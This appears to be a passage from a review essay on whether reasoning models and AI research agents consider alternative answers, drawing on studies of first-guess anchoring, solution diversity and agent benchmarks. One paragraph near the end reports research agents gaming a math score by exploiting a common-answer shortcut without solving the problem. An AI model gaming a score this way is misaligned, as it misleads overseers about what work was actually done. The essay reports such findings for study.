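The candidate-answer counts don't cover what happens before the first candidate appears, which is when the model would compare options. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far reasoning moves a model from its initial guess. They closed the reasoning section before it began, so the model had to answer immediately, and collected 64 guesses per question. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 3.3% of the time, while its reasoned answer was right 76.7% of the time. Reasoning evidently produces answers that the model would hardly ever give immediately.

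The initial guess still affected the length of the reasoning, which was 21–43% longer when the guesses were further from the final answer. The model took about as long to reach its first answer in either case. Deleting the question from the prompt once that answer appeared cut the remaining text by 31–53%, with little change in accuracy. The extra text therefore seems to be largely rechecking prompted by a conflict with the initial guess.

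Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested whether models consider several answers when several are correct. Their puzzles assign five items to five places under a list of exclusions that leaves two, four or six valid solutions, and the prompt allows any of them. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most common solution made up 58–72% of its valid answers, compared with the 26% expected if it chose evenly. Yet when the researchers added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models found that solution 95–100% of the time on average, regardless of how rarely they gave it without those facts.

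A simple search procedure often predicted a model's most common answer. It starts with the item that has the fewest possible places, tries places in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. On new puzzles, it was right 63–69% of the time for the three main models, compared with 21% for a random pick. Reversing the listed order of the places shifted the models' answers accordingly. The models behave as if they replace each option that fails and report the first solution that works, without comparing it with others. A model reasoning this way about the bakery would stop at the repair if the repair looked feasible.

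The written reasoning may not show every option a model weighs, however. Okcu and colleagues tracked an agent's preference among four moves in their key-and-door game as it reasoned. The preference switched six times on average before it settled. Words for directions appeared as explicit answers 29 times before that point and 1,751 times after it, so the agent hardly ever named a move while its preference was still changing. This supports the objection that models weigh options without writing them down. But all four moves were always available, so the shifting preference doesn't show that a model would think of an unlisted plan. Unwritten weighing also doesn't seem to produce varied answers, since removing the written reasoning from Olmo 3 left its diversity unchanged on most tasks.

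### The pull of a first answer

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised model that draws one hypothesis and then writes reasoning that rarely contradicts it. Actual models are less rigid. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model answered multiple-choice questions about images, and it settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 34% of its errors and later in the rest.

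Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model is less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Most versions of the second prompt also included advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Gemma never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the prompt included no advice.

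The same model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. A model can thus stick too closely to a first answer that is visible in the conversation, but overcorrect when given an opposing argument. Someone who wants a second opinion from the same model should probably ask in a new conversation and leave out the first answer.

A newer model shows a similar tendency in medical cases. *CLIMB* (2026) tests diagnosis in patients who have two conditions at once. When both were equally severe, GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other, even though it was prompted not to stop at one diagnosis.

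### Revising open-ended work

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, but a baker can choose among many plans. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight leading models of the time a more open task: write four new trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying known examples. After receiving feedback on which questions had failed, the models explained the failures, wrote advice to themselves and tried again.

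The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Among the 567 revisions that failed again, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the original, most strikingly copying. Chance alone would have produced a rate of 74.7%, because a few kinds of fault were so common. A model can also repeat a fault without repeating an option, for example by copying a different riddle the second time.

A plain retry that only asked for replacements worked as well as reflection with two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, a full explanation of the failure, did somewhat better overall, but the advantage was not reliable within most individual models. Much of the improvement therefore came from having another attempt. Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more than the others.

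### Telling a model to look for alternatives

A user could directly ask the model for the missing comparison. To test whether this helps, researchers would ideally give a model the same amount of computation with and without an instruction to list alternatives or argue the opposite, then report how many final choices changed and how many improved. Few published experiments come close to this design.

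Hou and Tang told models to list every valid solution and then choose one at random. They measured breadth as the effective number of solutions a model uses, divided by the total number of valid solutions.

| Instruction or change | Change in breadth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose at random among the valid solutions | −2 to +2 |
| List all solutions, then choose: gpt-oss-20b | +23 |
| List all solutions, then choose: Olmo 3.1 32B | +20 |
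| List all solutions, then choose: Qwen3-1.7B | −10 |
| Relabel the places and shuffle the facts for each request | +28 to +39 |

Listing also reduced the validity rate of Olmo's answers by 19.9 points. Shuffling kept validity within 3 points of its original level and needed no instruction. For the bakery, the equivalent might be to describe the morning several times with the details in a different order, so that the school next door sometimes comes before the oven. But all the solutions to these puzzles are equally good, so the experiment measures how varied the choices are and can't show whether they improve.

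*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of arguing the opposite. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. At each turn it guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they fit. If its guess is "all even", it can test 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 3, 5, 7, which doesn't. Only the second test can reveal that the true rule is broader than the guess.

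One instruction to the models was to build a test opposite in some respect to the last one. Another was to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The table averages the results over models.

| Rule found within 45 turns | No instruction | Opposite test | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models with reasoning off | 19% | 25% | 13% |

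The paper's main reported improvement, from 42% to 56%, thus applies only to models that reason before they reply. Reasoning alone did not make the models test against their guesses more often. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found more rules but proposed 0.14 contrary tests for every confirming one, versus 0.50 with reasoning off.

Most of the reasoning models wrote more text per turn under these instructions, but two comparisons used nearly equal computation. With the two-rule instruction, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 34% to 58% while its text per turn grew by only 1%. With the opposite-test instruction, QwQ-32B's rose from 50% to 59% while it wrote less per turn. Each percentage is based on 80 games. A game counts as a success if any guess in it is right, so the gains are in coverage, not in the accuracy of a final choice.

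D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro do report changes in final answers. They ran a small Qwen model a second time with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. In mathematics, 15.8% of 320,000 answers went from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 32% to 41%. The second run corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose because the model had been wrong more often than right. On crosswords, gains and losses nearly cancelled out (6.5% and 6.0%). The instruction didn't mention alternatives, and the second run used extra computation.

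*Could you be wrong* (2025) shows with selected examples that asking a model "could you be wrong?" after it answers can bring up alternatives that the answer left out. The wording of such requests can also change what a model values. When Choi and colleagues told 12 models to focus on resolving the conflict in a moral dilemma, all 12 chose the added compromises and reframings more often than under a neutral prompt. If a model chooses an unusual option after being told to consider alternatives, it may have newly thought of that option, or only inferred that the user wants something unusual.

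A program can also insert alternatives into the reasoning. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) replaced selected steps in a model's solution with different ones and let the model continue. With four replacements per step, at least one answer was right on 394 of 500 problems (again a measure of coverage), compared with 224 for the model's default answers. Ordinary resampling of the same steps reached 372, so most of the gain came from branching rather than from the inserted alternatives.

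### Whether newer models revise more

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that later ones explore more. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) found that, in over half of samples, models continued for many steps after first reaching the right answer, and that stronger models were not substantially better. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning branches less and follows a more direct path to the answer than that of the other leading models they compared.

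Less branching in Astra's written reasoning could mean that it considers fewer options or that it considers some without writing them down. OpenAI's documentation, which Luo, Ren and colleagues quote, describes the model as less likely to verbalize its reasoning. The news site Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to a design called recurrent depth. For such models, counting the alternatives in the text will increasingly understate how many the model has considered.

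## Whether more varied ideas improve research and engineering agents

Research agents offer a practical way to test whether a wider range of options leads to better results. An agent receives a problem with a measurable goal, such as making an image classifier more accurate. It proposes a change, writes and runs the code, checks the score and tries again. At the end, it submits the version that scored best.

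A score makes selection much easier, so a wider range of ideas should help here if it helps anywhere. But the agent also has to make each idea work, which adds a factor to the earlier identity:

P(better approach submitted) = P(proposed) × P(working code, given proposed) × P(selected, given working code)

A correlation between varied ideas and high scores doesn't show that variety raises scores. A stronger model may both propose more kinds of ideas and write better code, in which case variety and scores would rise together even if variety had no effect. To test whether variety helps, researchers have to change it while keeping the model the same.

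### Making an agent less varied

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined the correlation and then ran such an experiment. They analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent wins a medal if it ranks high enough against the human entrants. Each agent began by drafting up to five ideas. They recorded the kind of model each idea proposed to train, such as decision trees or a transformer, and measured diversity as the entropy of these choices.

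Diversity and medal rate had a correlation of 0.57, but the agents fell into two clusters. Agents using OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss models averaged 3.5 distinct architectures in their first five ideas, while agents using three other models averaged 2.8 and won fewer medals. A difference in general ability between the two groups could by itself produce much of the correlation.

In the experiment, every agent used DeepSeek-R1 and only the prompt changed. The normal prompt showed the model its earlier drafts and asked for variety, with a simple idea first and more advanced ones later. The low-diversity prompt dropped both requests and asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts. With this prompt, the share of tasks with at most two architectures among the five drafts rose from 40% to 70%. The table gives results for two search methods on 22 tasks.

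| | Greedy search, normal | Greedy search, low diversity | Monte Carlo tree search, normal | Monte Carlo tree search, low diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that won a medal | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Average score (100 = best human) | 89 | 83 | 91 | 82 |

The prompt clearly affected performance, but much of the loss came from agents that had nothing to submit. In two competitions on text normalisation, the low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that these two competitions account for about half of the lost medals. They may account for even more of the lost score. If an attempt without a valid submission counts as zero, the fall from 98% to 92% would by itself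 lower an average of 89 to about 84.

Variety therefore helped largely by making it more likely that an agent had at least one idea it could get working. This benefit doesn't require any of the extra ideas to be better than the first, and it should shrink as models become better programmers. The experiment is limited as evidence for increasing variety, because it reduced the agents' usual variety instead. Removing the request for advanced ideas may also have lost them some medals, regardless of its effect on diversity.

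### Many approaches or one taken further

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, first reported that varied exploration was associated with better results, but later found no such link in a more controlled version of the benchmark.

In the first version, from February 2026, three agents worked on eight research problems, with up to 100 steps on each. A separate model turned each version of an agent's code into a vector, and diversity was the average distance of these vectors from their centre. Diversity correlated positively with results on five of the eight problems, though only by a lenient standard that accepted p-values up to 0.15. The correlation was 0.84 for continual learning, where a system must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and −0.20 for estimating cause and effect.

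Zou and colleagues concluded that diversity isn't decisive when the agent stays the same and the model changes. An agent called The AI Scientist had a diversity of 28.5 with GPT-5 and 20.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it achieved the best result on four problems with Gemini and on only one with GPT-5. Among the agents, Claude Code had the least varied solutions and generally weaker results, but it completed only 7% of its steps on average, and stopping early could explain both.

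For the second version, in May, Zou and colleagues ran six agents on 18 problems, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final score. Agents did better when they improved early, moved far from the starting code and concentrated on a few directions. A simple agent that keeps a change only if it raises the score improved results by 0.192 on a normalised scale, and the most elaborate tree search improved them by 0.193.

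The two versions used different measures of diversity, which may explain part of the disagreement. An agent can have a high average distance from the centre by moving far in one direction, even if it tries few kinds of solution.

The best strategy also depended on the problem. Keeping only improvements worked well where small changes often helped, whereas tree search and evolutionary search tended to do better where most changes failed. The researchers then built an agent that starts by keeping only improvements and explores several branches once it stops improving. It outperformed the other six, which is early evidence that widening the search is most useful after the current approach has stalled.

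### Supplying the ideas

If a lack of good ideas holds agents back, giving them good ideas should help. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on seven recent research competitions. GPT-4o received either human ideas, taken from leading papers and top competitors' reports, or ideas from a separate agent using o1, an early reasoning model. On the benchmark's scale, a score of 0 matches the organisers' baseline and 100 matches the best human entry.

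| Source of ideas | Rainfall prediction | Machine unlearning | Average of seven competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 47.5 | −18.0 | 5.4 |
| People | 12.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| The o1 agent | 39.4 | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Neither source of ideas helped consistently. Since the human ideas came from successful work, the agent's difficulty was probably implementing them. The averages depend heavily on the two competitions shown, so they are too noisy to rank the sources. GPT-4o is also far behind current models at programming.

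Ideas that arrive partway through the work seem to help more. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026), a coding model can call a second model for advice. The second model reads the code and results so far and suggests one next step. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, the average score on 51 MLE-bench tasks rose from 50.6 to 58.5 out of 100.

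Simply having an adviser might make an agent work longer, so the researchers also replaced the adviser with fixed messages on 22 easier tasks.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 69.7 |
| A message that there are no suggestions | 68.7 |
| A message to keep improving the solution | 75.0 |
| Specific advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 |

The vague message accounts for 5.3 of the 10.4 points gained, though the paper describes its effect as slight. Such agents often stop at their first working solution, so encouraging them to continue is useful in itself. The remaining 5.1 points are a better estimate of what the ideas contributed.

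The benefit also depended on the coder. The same adviser raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a much weaker programmer, only from 25.4 to 28.0. When the researchers trained a small adviser by rewarding suggestions that raised the score, the Claude coder's average with its advice rose from 53.2 to 58.4, about the same as with Claude's own advice. The coder received one suggestion at a time, so these gains come from better ideas and provide little evidence about whether more varied ideas help.

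*REI* (2026) comes closer to separating quality from variety. It compares an idea-generating model with and without extra training meant to stop its proposals from collapsing onto one method. After the researchers built the proposals, the first-try success rate was 69% with the extra training and 68% without it, compared with 31% for GPT-5.5. Preventing collapse evidently did little for the first proposal, although variety should matter more over several tries.

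### Ideas that look good on paper

Running an experiment can take weeks, so people often choose between research ideas before anyone has tried them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the ideas are carried out. They took ideas from the earlier study in which only about 200 of 4,000 model-written ideas per topic were distinct, and randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change experimental details but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

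| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but it does not show that those ideas were worse than people's.

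The way the model's ideas were chosen may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the original system removed duplicates and then ranked the remaining ideas in a tournament. Picking the most appealing of many untested ideas favours those that sound better than they are, much as best-of-n favours candidates with inflated scores. If the reviewers' preferences overlapped with the model's rankings, the reviewers would have overrated these ideas too.

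A missing research idea that a model prefers to its own therefore still needs an outside check, even if experts prefer it too.

### Letting a score decide

Evolutionary program search avoids judging ideas on paper by running every proposal:

1. A program keeps a pool of working solutions, each written as code.
2. It shows a language model one or more of them and asks for a changed version.
3. It runs the new version and scores it.
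4. It adds good versions to the pool, and the cycle repeats.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, work roughly like this. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes FunSearch's results as real mathematical advances and emphasises that an automatic check determines which programs are kept.

Such a search can succeed even if the model rarely proposes anything good. Suppose 1% of changes are improvements. With a reliable score, the search can keep each improvement and build on it, as in tree search with feedback at every step. Ten improvements in a row would then take about 1,000 attempts on average, compared with 10^20 if the model had to make all ten at once.

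*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with similar odds. Over eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that human engineers developed over two years. The best of many noisy grades can be a fluke, so the researchers also tested the final agent on four other benchmarks, where it matched or beat the human-engineered one. Each rewrite started from the best agent so far, so this search didn't depend on keeping a varied pool of agents.

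Variety did improve results in an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, sharing their code and findings. When all nine chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels. In another setup, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data (Anthropic, *automated alignment researchers*). The team then kept a wider range of approaches, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

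This is the most direct evidence here that widening an agent team's ideas can improve its results. However, it compares only two teams of nine, and people supplied the directions and may have known which areas were promising.

A later study with more runs didn't find the same benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The variety of the agents' methods stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores kept rising, and teams that explored more broadly did no better. The 30 runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas also did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

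The studies are compatible if adding variety helps mainly when agents have less than some minimum. The later agents began with a literature survey and might never have become as narrow as Wen and colleagues' undirected team. Giving a run one human idea also doesn't widen its range much, since the agent has to try that idea first.

Selecting ideas by automatic score keeps rare tricks as well as rare good ideas. On a set of mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues' agents exploited the fact that the most common answer was often correct, and so scored well without solving the intended problem.

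### The strongest models and human experts

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models, including several recent ones, with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, with up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The same coding agent did all the programming, which removes most of the difference in coding skill that complicates the other comparisons.

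Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15–4.37). At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40 hours. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

To see how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

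- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published parts.
- Modified: a published part with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. None of the experts' submissions counted as invented either, with 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Tuned submissions were the most common among the least efficient runs, and composed ones were the most common among the rest. Older models such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

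The strongest models outperformed experts on these tasks despite whatever narrowness remains in their ideas, but this doesn't show that they consider every good option. The efficiency measure depends on how quickly a model reaches an expert's score, not on how many approaches it considers. Scores far above the experts' are also possible on these tasks, so models and experts may have missed the same better ideas.

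The models had some weaknesses in judgement as well. Unlike the strongest experts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

The tasks specified the problem and provided a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four of them, the researchers withheld the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who also lacked it.
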